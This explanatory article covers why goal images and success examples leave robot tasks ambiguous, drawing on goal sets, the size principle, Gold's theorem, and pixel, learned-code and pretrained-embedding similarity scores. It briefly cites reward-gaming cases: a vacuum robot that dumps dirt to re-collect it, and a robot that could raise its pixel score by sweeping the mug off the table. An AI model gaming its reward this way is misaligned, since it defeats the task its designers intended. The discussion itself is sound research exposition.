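# Underspecification of goals given as images or success examples

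## Stating a task by showing its outcome

A goal image is a picture of a scene as it should look when a task is done. A success example is an observation, usually a picture, that shows the task complete but not the actions that led there. Robotics researchers use both to tell a learning robot what to do. A person photographs the finished job, once or many times, so that an engineer doesn't have to write a program to score the robot's behaviour.

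However, a photograph records everything in front of the camera, including the lighting, the furniture and the robot's own arm, and the person who took it usually cares about only a small part of that. Goal images and success examples are therefore *underspecified*, meaning they are compatible with several ideas of what counts as done, and something other than the pictures has to determine which one applies.

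### States, observations and rewards

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a physical or simulated robot) improves by trial and error. For example, in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm to push mugs onto a coaster using camera images.

The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment: where the mug and the coaster stand, the angle of every joint in the arm, whether there is coffee in the mug. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors deliver, here a grid of colour values from a camera. An *action* is a command to the motors, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, nowadays usually a neural network, and the *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. Training adjusts the policy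 to make the total reward over an attempt as high as possible on average. (Papers that work from images often use "state" for the camera image itself, Singh and colleagues' among them. It is convenient notation, but it hides a difference that matters a good deal for goal images.)

If the programmer had access to the state, the reward for the mug task would be one line of code that returns 1 if the centre of the mug is within three centimetres of the centre of the coaster and 0 otherwise. To compute the reward from pixels, the program would first have to find the mug in the image, at any angle and in any light, which is a computer vision project of its own. Singh and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of training robots end to end from images, which is to avoid building a perception system by hand. The usual workaround is extra hardware. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work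 that used thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to register the position of a door. Each new task needs its own instruments, which an ordinary kitchen doesn't have.

*Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains image classifiers because some kinds of success are hard to define with explicit rules, even with good sensors. A written reward can still be wrong. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner robot rewarded for picking up dirt can dump the dirt back on the floor and pick it up again.

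### One goal image, or a set of successes

Recognising a finished task is often much easier than writing a program that recognises it. Goal images and success examples both rely on this.

A single goal image normally serves as input to a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that chooses actions based on both the current observation and a goal. The user can then change the task by changing the image. According to *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024), this approach is attractive because every state the agent could reach defines a task, so one policy can serve many tasks without anyone having to write a reward function for each.

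With a set of success examples, a user can show that a task has more than one acceptable ending. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) uses the case of opening a door, where the examples are observations of the world with the door open. The door may be ajar in one and wide open in another. If the set contains only one example, the problem becomes the same as reaching a single goal.

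The most direct way to turn a goal image into a signal an algorithm can use is to score each camera view by its similarity to that image. Systems usually compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents images, and rarely compare raw pixels. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a real robot arm one picture of the final state and no intermediate pictures. A network predicts how the embedding of the scene would change under many candidate sequences of actions. A planner then looks for the sequence whose predicted embedding ends up closest to that of the goal image, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The score steers planning directly here, but other systems use it as the reward during training.

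Hindsight relabeling trains an agent on its own past attempts. Whatever an attempt was meant to achieve, the algorithm treats the outcome it reached as if that had been the goal.

When a task is specified by success examples, the reward usually comes from a *success classifier*, a model that estimates from an observation whether the task is done. *PAKT* (2026), a system for assembly work such as inserting pegs and memory modules, uses a separate classifier for each of its four tasks. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

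### What the pictures save, and what they cost

None of this requires the user to program anything beyond the general learning system. Nor does anyone have to demonstrate the whole task by guiding the arm by hand or steering it remotely. Fu and colleagues describe the difference as showing *what* the outcome is rather than *how* to achieve it. The user doesn't even need to be able to do the task the way the robot does. Eysenbach and colleagues mention a user with two arms who collects examples for a one-armed robot, and a user who finds pictures of success on the internet.

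The goal also has the same form as the agent's observations. The same network can process a goal image and a camera view, and the system can compare the results without first working out what a word refers to. Text instructions can also be underspecified. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a household robot to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on the table, which leaves open where the fork goes relative to the plate. *π0.7* (2026), a generalist robot model, takes pictures of the desired near future alongside its text instructions for a similar reason, because "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

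There is some evidence that showing a task's outcome helps. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that policies given a visual goal outperformed policies given text alone on task chains of every length tested, from one step to five. Zholus and colleagues report more mixed results on real robots in *RoboJEPA*. Their largest model lifted an object in 50% of attempts from a goal image, while π0.5, a model that follows written instructions, never succeeded. But π0.5 did better at picking an object up and placing it elsewhere, succeeding in 53% of attempts compared with 27% for their model. They do not treat this as a direct comparison because the models were also trained differently, and they suspect π0.5 never succeeded at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its fine-tuning data.

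An image of an outcome doesn't show how to reach it. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) gives the example of a loaded dishwasher, which teaches an agent nothing about the long sequence of actions that loaded it, so training can be very slow. An image of the outcome also can't express a preference about how the agent gets there. *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Ghosh, Gupta and Levine, 2018) lists manipulation that penalizes poor-quality motion as one of many real tasks that can't be reduced to reaching a goal.

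Someone also has to produce the picture. A mug must be on a coaster before it can be photographed there, and if a person has to put it there, they have already done the robot's task that time. Zholus and colleagues made their goal images by running the arm through a preset motion and placing the object by hand. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this staging by using an image editor to generate the goal from the current camera view and a written instruction, but the editor then has to get the details right, including those the instruction leaves out.

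### The goal set

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) make the central problem precise in *Rearrangement*. They study tasks in which an agent must bring a physical environment into a specified condition, and they note that the desired end state is generally not unique. They write the set of acceptable goal states as *S\**, a subset of all possible states. This *goal set* contains every state the person would accept as success. In their formulation, the agent does not have access to *S\**. It receives a goal specification derived from *S\**, which may be an image, a sentence or something else, and must still reach a state in *S\**.

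A person photographs the mug on its coaster and gives the photograph to the robot. The picture also shows bright light from one side, the robot arm at the edge of the frame, open blinds behind the table, and a spoon near the coaster. The photograph shows only one member of the goal set, because the person would accept the mug anywhere on the coaster, at any hour, with the arm in any position, the blinds open or shut, and the spoon in the drawer.

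Whether the mug rests on the coaster is a *task-relevant feature*, a property that success depends on. The light, the arm's pose, the open blinds and the spoon's position are *incidental details*, which are visible in the picture although success does not depend on them. A *distractor* is an object, movement or background in the scene where the robot works that has nothing to do with the task, such as the spoon, or the blinds swaying in a draught.

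A photograph of the desired outcome doesn't show which details are part of the goal and which are incidental. Two people could take exactly the same picture of a table, and the spoon in it could matter very much to the one laying the table for coffee but be incidental to the other.

*Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes an image as *I* = *R*(*y*, *η*), in slightly simplified notation, where *R* is a rendering process, *y* is the task-relevant physical state, and *η* is everything irrelevant, such as illumination, background and sensor noise. A goal image has its own *y* and *η*, and the agent has to infer *y* from *I*. But someone has to decide what belongs in *y* before the formula can be applied, and that depends on the task. The paper lists the robot's joint configuration as an example of task-relevant state. That is sensible for controlling an arm, but for the mug it would make the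 arm's pose part of the goal, which the person never intended.

More pictures help specify the goal, but they can still leave it ambiguous. If the first photograph shows the blinds open, a second with the blinds shut shows that they don't have to be open. But if the arm is parked on the left in all fifty photographs, it remains unclear whether the arm has to be there. Each success example is a point inside the goal set, and the examples don't show where the set's boundary lies.

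Eysenbach and colleagues similarly argue that success examples, even together with a record of the robot's experience, do not determine how likely a state is to count as success. This probability also depends on how often the user visited each state while collecting the examples. In their illustration, a person tidying up mostly puts things on shelves at eye level, while the robot's experience is mostly with shelves near the ground. An algorithm that assumes the person and the robot visit states equally often will rate the eye-level shelves as more satisfactory. Some assumption about the user's visit frequencies is unavoidable, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier methods assumed they matched the robot's without saying so.

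### Underspecified and overspecified

Researchers criticize goal images for two seemingly opposite reasons. Batra and colleagues warn that a goal image "may be underspecified", mainly because some objects may be out of view, and many placements of those objects would fit the image equally well. Sundaresan and colleagues object that goal images "overspecify goals in unnecessary detail", though they grant shortly before this that an image of the final scene could fully specify the intended goal.

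These claims are compatible if we distinguish the picture from the way a system uses it. The photograph of the mug is underspecified because it fits many goal sets. A system that tries to match everything in the photograph uses one of the smallest of these sets: this mug at this exact spot, under this light, with the arm back at the edge of the frame, the blinds open and the spoon where it was. The goal is then *overspecified*, because the system treats incidental details as requirements alongside the task-relevant features. A robot working that way may put effort into matching its arm pose that should go into placing the mug, and it cannot fully succeed in the evening, when the light has changed. Overspecification is one way of resolving the underspecification, but a poor one for most household purposes. A system that ignores too much makes the opposite mistake, and might accept a bowl on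 the coaster.

How far a system goes in either direction depends on its training. Chatterjee and colleagues gave existing goal-conditioned policies goal images from a range of image generators and compared the policies' success with the images' qualities. Success correlated strongly with whether the image showed the right object in the right final state (a rank correlation of about 0.9) and essentially not at all with photorealism. Those policies evidently did not treat every visual detail as part of the goal. But this is a correlation across a fairly small number of generators, and it does not establish that the policies would have ignored the spoon.

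Designers can also narrow the choice before any learning or planning starts. In a simulated pushing task, Zholus and colleagues gave the arm the same pose in the goal image as at the start, so only the object's position differed between the first view and the goal. *PAKT* feeds its classifiers pictures from cameras on the robot's wrist, chosen for their relevance to each task. A close view of the coaster from the wrist would leave out the blinds and possibly the spoon.

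## Why the same examples fit many different tasks

Counting the goals that fit an image shows how ambiguous it is. Suppose the photograph of the mug on its coaster has 20 features that may or may not matter, each with two possible values, such as whether the mug stands on the coaster, whether the blinds are open and whether a spoon lies nearby. A *reading* of the photograph is any goal set the photograph is compatible with. The simplest readings require some features to match the photograph and let the rest vary. Each feature is either required or not, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, readings of this kind. They range from requiring all 20 features, so that only the photographed scene counts as success, to requiring none, so that every scene does.

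This family is small because it leaves out goals with alternatives, such as "the mug is on the coaster or in the dishwasher". Twenty two-valued features describe 2²⁰ different scenes. If the goal set could be any collection of scenes that includes the photographed one, there are 2 to the power 1,048,575 candidates, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

### How variety narrows the choice

A second photograph that differs only in the blinds rules out the half of the million readings that include the blinds. In general, if *k* features have the same value in all the photographs, 2ᵏ readings remain.

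Suppose that 20 incidental details accompany the features that success depends on, and that each detail independently takes one of two values with equal probability in every photograph. Each photograph after the first has a 1/2 chance of matching the first on a given detail, so that detail stays constant over *n* photographs with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. For five photographs this probability is 1/16, so an average of 20/16 = 1.25 incidental details stay constant, and the chance that none does is about 28%. For ten photographs the average falls to about 0.04.

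This is encouraging, because each additional picture halves the expected number of survivors. Even with 1,000 incidental details, 11 pictures bring it below one.

But the calculation assumes that the details vary evenly and independently, which they don't in real kitchens. If a cupboard door is shut 95% of the time, it will be shut in all of five pictures with probability 77%, and in all of twenty with probability 36%. The lack of independence is the bigger problem, because people tend to take their photographs with one camera, in one room, within the same hour. If 12 of the 20 details are constant within a session, at least 2¹² = 4,096 readings still fit the pictures, however many the person takes in that session. Only more sessions can vary those details. Fifty photographs taken in one room over five afternoons count as five examples of the weather and one of the room.

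Someone who wants the robot to ignore the room therefore has to photograph mugs in several rooms. To do that, they have to realize beforehand that the robot could mistake the room for part of the goal, which is hard because to a person it obviously isn't.

### What success examples can never rule out

Varied success examples can rule out an interpretation of the goal that is too narrow, because some successes fall outside it, but no success example can rule out one that is too broad, because it already includes every success. For example, the interpretation that any scene counts as a success fits every possible set of success examples.

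The same problem is well known in the theory of language learning, where a "language" is a set of strings and the learner sees only strings that belong to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, consider two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only the strings of even length. Suppose a learner claims to name the right one after some fixed number of examples. An adversary can show it that many strings of even length, wait for its answer, and then declare the other language to be the true one, which is consistent with every example the learner has seen. The same argument applies to success examples if "the mug is on the coaster" replaces even length and "any scene counts" replaces all strings.

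In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every set in certain infinite families, even from an endless sequence of examples that eventually includes every member of the target set. The learner guesses the set after each example, and it succeeds if its guess is correct from some point on and never changes again. One family for which this is impossible is an endless chain of sets, each contained in the next, together with the set that combines them all. For the mug, the chain could be "on the coaster, with at most *k* other objects on the table" for *k* = 0, 1, 2, ..., and the combined set would be "on the coaster, with any number of other objects".

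Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that also works for the table. A teacher shows the learner tables with nothing but the mug until it guesses *k* = 0, then includes tables with one other object until it guesses *k* = 1, and so on. If the learner keeps revising forever, it never settles on "any number", which is the right answer for the whole sequence. If it gets stuck at some *k*, the teacher keeps showing tables with up to *k* + 1 other objects, and the learner stays wrong. If it jumps to "any number" after seeing, say, at most three other objects, the teacher never shows more than three, which makes that answer wrong. Johnson stresses that this defeats every possible learner, including those with a built-in preference for simple hypotheses and those that treat the absence of some kind of example as evidence against it.

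The theorem does not cover the million readings of the 20-feature photograph. Gold also showed that a learner can identify the target in any *finite* collection of sets (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024, *On the Limits of Language Generation*). Here the learner can guess that every feature that has been constant so far must match, and drop a feature as soon as it varies. If the examples eventually include every kind of success, the guess ends up correct, but no one can tell in advance when that will happen, and the learner never has proof that it has finished. A robot trained on a fixed folder of photographs also has a deadline, and Johnson points out that very few families of sets remain learnable with one, for the same reason as in the even-length example.

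Johnson also doubts that the theorem matters much in practice, because it requires a learner to succeed on every possible sequence of examples, including perverse ones that real learners don't get. So Gold's result is no reason to expect robots to fail to learn from photographs. It does show that their success must depend on something besides what positive examples logically imply.

The table family becomes learnable if the person also supplies scenes labelled as unsuccessful. The learner can guess "any number of objects" until it sees a failure with, for instance, five objects on the table, which leaves only *k* = 0 to 4.

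A robot doesn't have to know the whole goal set to bring about one state inside it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a similar result for language: for any countable list of infinite candidate languages, an algorithm can reach a point after which it produces only new, valid strings, even where identifying the language is impossible. It may do this by generating strings from ever narrower parts of the language. The counterpart for a robot would be to reproduce everything the photographs have in common. But unlike the algorithm, which can write any string, the robot can't reproduce some shared features, such as the afternoon light.

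### The size principle

Fifty photographs of mugs on coasters are compatible with the reading "any scene counts", but if that reading were correct, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that every photograph showed a mug on a coaster. Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, formalizes this intuition as the *size principle*. If the person draws each example at random from a goal set of *s* equally likely states, any particular state comes up with probability 1/*s*, and a particular series of *n* examples has probability 1/*s*ⁿ. This is the *likelihood* of the reading, the probability of the observed examples if that reading is correct. A reading that excludes any of the examples has likelihood zero.

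If two readings both fit the examples, and one covers 10 states while the other covers 100, their likelihoods after one example are 1/10 and 1/100, a ratio of 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow reading. After three examples they are 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The examples never rule out the broad reading, but the evidence against it quickly becomes strong.

The calculation combines likelihood with the *prior*, the probability of each reading before any examples are seen. If the broad reading started out 50 times as probable as the narrow one, it would still be 5 times as probable after one example. After three, the narrow reading would be 20 times as probable as the broad one.

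Tenenbaum tested the size principle on six people. They saw dots on a screen, each standing for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol, and guessed the rectangle the dots came from. Their rectangles extended further beyond the dots when the dots were widely spread, and less far when there were more dots. The size principle predicts both effects. A learner that always picks the smallest rectangle containing the dots would leave no margin, and one that ignores size would leave the same margin every time.

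When a reading lists features, the principle means that each two-valued feature on the list halves the size of the goal set and so doubles the reading's likelihood with every example that fits. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) uses this rule to infer tasks such as setting a dinner table. The robot learns from demonstrations, which also show the order of the steps, and each extra condition in a candidate task description doubles that description's likelihood per demonstration.

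They found that their earlier planning method, which tries to satisfy many candidate descriptions at once, can end up over-constrained. In one example, the robot assigns a 70% probability to having to place the bowl and leave the fork alone, and 30% to also having to place the plate before the bowl. The robot places the plate and then the bowl because this satisfies both descriptions, even though the plate is probably unnecessary. To address this, they have the robot perform the version of the task whose acceptability is most uncertain and ask the teacher whether it was acceptable. This can provide examples of failure, which success examples lack. In a user study, the specifications learned this way had an average similarity of 0.86 to the intended ones.

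### When the examples are not a random draw

Even with random examples, the size principle can favour an incidental detail. If the blinds happen to be open in all five photographs, the reading that requires open blinds gains a factor of 2⁵ = 32 over an otherwise identical reading that ignores them. The reading that ignores the blinds then remains more probable only if the prior odds in its favour were greater than 32 to 1.

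With fifty photographs from a single session, the factor for each constant detail is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, which no sensible prior can outweigh. But this calculation assumes that the person drew the photographs at random from the whole goal set, when they actually drew them from the part that was convenient on one afternoon. More pictures from the same session therefore make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

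People also break the assumption by sampling unevenly from the outcomes they would accept. Someone who is asked for examples of a mug on a coaster may centre the mug each time, although they would accept it near the edge. Similarly, Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who mostly tidies things onto eye-level shelves.

Sometimes the examples aren't drawn from the goal set. If a robot tries things at random and a person labels each result, the robot's behaviour determines which scenes come up, regardless of the task. Tenenbaum calls the appropriate model for such cases *weak Bayes*. Under this model, every reading that fits the labels has the same likelihood, so the readings' relative probabilities depend only on the prior, not on the size of their goal sets.

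People partly adjust for how examples were chosen. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which learners tended to generalize differently from identical examples, depending on whether a knowledgeable or a naive person had chosen them. According to *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, adults treat missing sentences as evidence only when the way the sentences are generated warrants it. But people adjust unreliably. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when told that the examples came from within the category, but still not consistently. An algorithm that applies one sampling assumption to every folder of pictures does not adjust.

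Size also depends on how states are counted. If the robot's software records the light as one of two levels, requiring the photographed light level doubles the likelihood of each example. If it records 1,000 levels, the same requirement multiplies the likelihood by 1,000, even though the world and the photographs are the same.

### This couch or any couch

A photograph of a couch may mean "go to this couch" or "go to a couch". Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022) address this ambiguity in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, which presents a benchmark for robots navigating unfamiliar homes. A robot given a picture of a bed fails if it stops near a different bed, whereas in a related task the goal is a category such as "bed" and stopping near any bed counts as success. To explain why they chose the stricter goal, they give the example of a user who asks whether a laptop is on *their* desk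 and shows the robot a picture of the desk.

They argue that an image of a couch in one room clearly distinguishes it from the couches in other rooms. That is true once the robot knows that a particular couch is meant, but this information has to come from the benchmark's rules because the picture can't convey it.

Much of their work consists of removing other ambiguities. Earlier benchmarks took goal images at random locations, so that many showed a bare wall or a hallway that could be almost anywhere. Krantz and colleagues require the picture to show one object prominently. At least 70% of the object's observable surface must be in view, and the object must fill a minimum share of the frame that depends on its size. Only 69% of the objects in their training set had any picture that passed. For an average chair, 17 of 178 candidate views were good enough. (Some objects remain difficult even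 in a good picture. A toilet looks much like any other toilet, and only its surroundings identify it.)

Krantz and colleagues also define success as reaching the photographed object, whereas previous benchmarks defined it as reaching the spot where the camera had stood. They vary the height and lens of the goal camera so that the picture resembles one taken by a person rather than by the robot. A photograph of a couch can thus have two different goal sets, one around the couch and one around the place where the photographer stood. Earlier researchers chose the second, which a household user would be less likely to want.

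When every photograph shows the same couch, the size principle favours that particular couch over the category. In a building with 50 couches, counting each as one state, one photograph favours "this couch" over "any couch" by 50 to 1, and three photographs of the same couch favour it by 125,000 to 1. A person who wants any couch can show three different ones, which rules out "this couch". But a user who finds one picture of a couch on the internet almost certainly means the category, since that couch isn't in the building, so the robot needs information about where the picture came from.

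### Where the choice comes from

If any set of scenes can be a goal set and all goal sets get equal weight, the photographs don't help determine which other scenes count as success. Take any scene that isn't among the photographs. Each goal set that fits the photographs and leaves that scene out can be paired with one that is identical except that it includes the scene. So exactly half of the goal sets that fit the photographs include the scene, whether it shows the mug a millimetre to the left or in pieces on the floor. The size principle lowers the probability of all unseen scenes by the same amount, so it still gives no reason to prefer one over another.

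Every system that generalizes from examples therefore has to favour some readings over others before it sees the examples. This preference is usually called an *inductive bias*, and the system has one whether or not its designers chose it. For instance, a network trained on success examples may favour whichever shared feature is easiest to detect, which could be the tablecloth.

The problem is easy to overlook because people have strong, largely shared biases about how to generalize from examples. In an experiment described in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, participants saw numbers such as 16, 23, 19 and 20 and judged which others belonged with them. Many complicated rules fit these numbers, but everyone generalized in more or less the same way, to numbers of similar magnitude.

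A bias stated as probabilities is a prior over tasks. *How people learn from sparse data*, taken from Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011), gives the example of a child who sees three different horses and hears the word "horse". The size principle counts against "all animals", but not against "all horses except Clydesdales", which is slightly smaller than "all horses" and fits just as well. Only the prior counts against it, because coherent categories are more likely to have a name. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), which infers task descriptions from observed behaviour, likewise calls good priors essential for avoiding overfitting or for learning from only one or two demonstrations. A designer can write such a prior by hand, or a system can learn one from many earlier tasks.

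The remaining option is to get more information from the person, and even a little can help a lot. If the spoon is in every photograph, being told "the spoon doesn't matter" eliminates half of the surviving feature lists. Being told "the mug has to be on the coaster" also eliminates half, and no number of success examples could have eliminated that half.

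## Scoring a scene by its similarity to a goal image

A similarity score is one way to supply an inductive bias. It has the form *d*(φ(*o*), φ(*g*)), where φ turns the robot's current view *o* and the goal image *g* into lists of numbers and *d* is the distance between them. The person setting the goal supplies only *g*, and whoever picks φ and *d* decides which differences between the two images count.

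These formulas also determine how much each difference counts. In the million readings of the mug photograph, a feature was either required or not. A score gives partial credit, so it sets, for example, how many centimetres of misplacement count as much as a given change in lighting. The robot can almost never reproduce the goal image exactly, so these trade-offs determine which mismatches it leaves uncorrected. They wouldn't matter if it could, because identical pictures have a distance of zero under any of these formulas.

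### Comparing pixels

The simplest φ leaves the image unchanged. For example, suppose a 64 by 64 grayscale image has 4,096 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It shows a mug of 6 by 6 pixels with brightness 0.25 on a table with brightness 0.75. The squared pixel distance between two such images is the sum of the squared differences in brightness at each pixel.

| Difference from the goal image | Pixels that change | Squared distance |
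| --- | --- | --- |
| Mug one pixel too far left | 12, by 0.5 | 3 |
| Mug missing | 36, by 0.5 | 9 |
| Mug somewhere else on the table | 72, by 0.5 | 18 |
| Whole image slightly brighter | 4,096, by 0.1 | 41 |
| Robot arm (400 pixels, as dark as the mug) somewhere else | 800, by 0.5 | 200 |

A misplaced mug changes 72 pixels, 36 where the mug should be and 36 where it is instead. A slight change in the light lowers the similarity score more than twice as much. A brightness shift of only 0.066 lowers it as much as the misplaced mug does.

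The other rows show similar problems. A missing mug is penalized half as much as a misplaced one, so a robot could improve its score by sweeping the mug off the table. The penalty is 18 whether the mug is 7 or 50 pixels from its place, so the robot gets no signal that it is moving the mug closer until the mug overlaps its target. The arm's position also counts 11 times as much as the mug's.

The light is less of a problem than the table suggests if it stays constant and the robot can't affect it, because it then adds the same 41 to every position of the mug and leaves their ranking unchanged. It does cause trouble when it varies between attempts, because a learning algorithm compares rewards across attempts, and when a designer sets a threshold for success. With a threshold of 10, a mug up to three pixels out of place passes in the light of the photograph, but no position passes once the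 room is 0.1 brighter. The arm is the more persistent problem because the robot moves it all the time.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) reject pixel distance as a reward in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different pixel by pixel. This general problem explains these numbers.

### Distances between learned codes

Their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), instead compares short codes produced by a *variational autoencoder*. One neural network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers (more precisely, a probability distribution over such lists, of which RIG uses the mean). A second, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the image from the list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and applies a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for the information in the code, but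 nobody specifies what any of the numbers should represent.

RIG trains the autoencoder on images collected while the robot acts at random, 100 for a simple reaching task and 10,000 for the other simulated tasks. The robot then practises by drawing a random code as an imagined goal and trying to reach it. Its reward at each step is −‖*e*(*s*) − *e*(*g*)‖, the negative distance between the code of its current view and the goal code. RIG also uses random codes to relabel past attempts. When a person later supplies a goal image, the encoder turns it into the same kind of code.

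Comparing codes instead of pixels changes how much each difference counts. Training pushes each number in the code towards the same bell curve across the training images. In an idealized case, one number holds the brightness and two hold the mug's position, and each varies over about the same range. A change in the light is then measured relative to how much the light varied during training, however many pixels it affects. This weighting is probably better for the mug, but nobody chose it, and it depends on what happened to vary while the robot was moving at random.

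A feature can affect the score only if the code records it, which also depends on the feature's size. RIG's training objective penalises the decoder, through the cross-entropy, for each pixel it gets wrong. With the brightness values above, redrawing a mug pixel as bare table adds about 0.79 bits to the penalty, so leaving out the mug adds about 28 bits per image. Recording exactly which of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 positions the mug occupies takes about 12 bits, so at β = 1 the objective favours recording it. Leaving out a screw of 2 by 2 pixels adds only about 3 bits, while recording its position still takes 12, so the objective favours omitting it. With β above about 2.4, it favours omitting the mug's exact position as well. By the same calculation, it strongly favours recording brightness, since an error of 0.1 adds nearly 150 bits.

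If the code omits the screw, a picture with the screw in its hole and one with the screw beside it have the same code, so success and failure get the same reward. The calculation leaves out the option of recording the screw's rough position, and real networks don't reach the optimum. Still, a reconstruction objective favours large, high-contrast features, while a task can depend on something small and pale.

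In a simulated puck-pushing comparison that changed only the reward, RIG's robot learned faster with the distance between codes than with pixel distance. Nair and colleagues also tried a distance that gives more weight to the numbers in the code to which the encoder assigns less uncertainty, and it did considerably worse than the plain code distance. They suspect that very small uncertainties produced enormous rewards. These two code distances used the same encoder, so the choice of *d* matters as well as the choice of φ.

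On a real arm, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 attempts, compared with 14.9 cm for an earlier method adapted to use pixel distance. That method also learned its policy directly from raw images, so the difference in reward doesn't explain the whole gap. In the simulated tests, Nair and colleagues measured how far both the objects and the arm were from their positions in the goal image. A robot gets credit on this measure for matching the arm's pose, so the results can't show whether the similarity score overspecifies the goal.

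### Embeddings trained for something else

A designer can use an encoder already trained on millions of internet images instead of training one for each robot. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, tested how well this works. Their framework, ZeST, has three interchangeable parts: an embedding network, a rule for turning embeddings into features, and a measure of similarity.

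They tried three networks. ResNet50 learned to name the object in a picture, MoCo learned from unlabelled pictures, and CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. For the features, they compared the plain embedding with a *delta* version, which needs a picture of the starting situation as well as the goal:

similarity( ψ(current view) − ψ(robot's first view), ψ(goal image) − ψ(starting image) )

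Here ψ is the embedding network. A user might supply one picture of a closed microwave and one of an open microwave, possibly without either showing the robot's own microwave. Subtraction tends to remove what the two pictures share. If ψ returned the raw pixels and the robot's kitchen were always 0.1 brighter than the user's, both of the robot's views would be 0.1 brighter, and the difference would cancel exactly. With a neural network it cancels only approximately. Delta features worked best for goals given as images when combined with *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. However, they require the person to provide extra information about what is supposed to change, in the form of the starting picture.

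To test the scores, Cui and colleagues ranked the frames of recorded attempts by similarity to the goal and counted how many of the top 25 showed the task completed. The table gives average results when the recordings covered one task at a time.

| Embedding network | Simulated kitchen, goal pictures from the same kitchen | Simulated kitchen, goal pictures from the internet | Real video clips of people opening things |
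| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 91% | 61% | 47% |
| MoCo | 87% | 43% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 78% | 30% | 90% |

Choosing frames at random would have succeeded 11% of the time in the kitchen, so all three networks captured something relevant. But the network that did best in the simulator did worst on real video. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With goal pictures from the internet, CLIP scored 80% and MoCo 1% on opening a sliding door, but CLIP scored 13% and MoCo 68% on one of the stove knobs. When Cui and colleagues mixed recordings of all the kitchen tasks, CLIP's average with internet pictures fell to 37% and the other two networks' averages fell to 1% or less.

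The way a network was trained does not reliably predict which features it preserves. ResNet50 was trained to name objects, which does not obviously require recording whether a microwave is open. That would suggest poor results throughout, but ResNet50 did as well as any network on the real clips. A designer therefore has to test the embedding on the task.

Cui and colleagues report that the scores are sensitive to how the image is cropped and to anything that blocks the view, so the robot arm often has to be out of the picture. The same microwave-opening sequence received different scores from different camera angles, and they recommend averaging over several cameras where possible. They also restrict the approach to tasks in which success changes how something looks and does not depend on its position. This excludes tasks such as putting a mug on a coaster.

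Within those limits, the scores can serve as a reward. A policy trained on recorded kitchen attempts with ZeST similarity as its reward reached about 91% of expert performance, compared with 81% for one that imitated the recordings. The experiment used goal images selected for their high similarity, so the result shows what is possible with well-chosen images.

### Distance as time to the goal

None of these embeddings accounts for what the robot can do. A mug just behind a closed glass door may look almost in place but still be many actions away from it. Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to embeddings learned by reconstruction, including RIG's. They define the distance between two states as half the average number of steps needed to get from one to the other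 and back, and train a network to estimate it from the agent's own experience.

The agent counts as having reached its goal when the estimated distance, measured in steps, falls below a threshold ε, so every state within ε of the goal counts as success. But the number of steps depends on the agent's policy, which changes during training. The set of successful states can therefore grow even though the goal and threshold stay the same. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues call this effect the "expanding ε-sphere". One remedy they propose is to measure the steps under a random policy, which doesn't change.

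*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method that learns a similar distance from videos of people doing everyday activities, without using a robot. VIP treats the last frame of a stretch of video as the goal and trains the embedding so that the distance to that frame reflects the number of frames left, with distant frames discounted. A robot is then rewarded at each step according to how much its distance to the goal image has fallen.

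VIP gives weight to whatever changes steadily as people complete a task. This is a reasonable guess at what matters in the task, and it covers small objects as well as large ones. Training gives less guidance about what doesn't matter. The wall behind a person looks the same in the first and last frames of a clip, so the network learns neither to count a difference in the wall nor to ignore it. If the goal image shows a different wall or different light from the robot's view, the effect on the distance is arbitrary.

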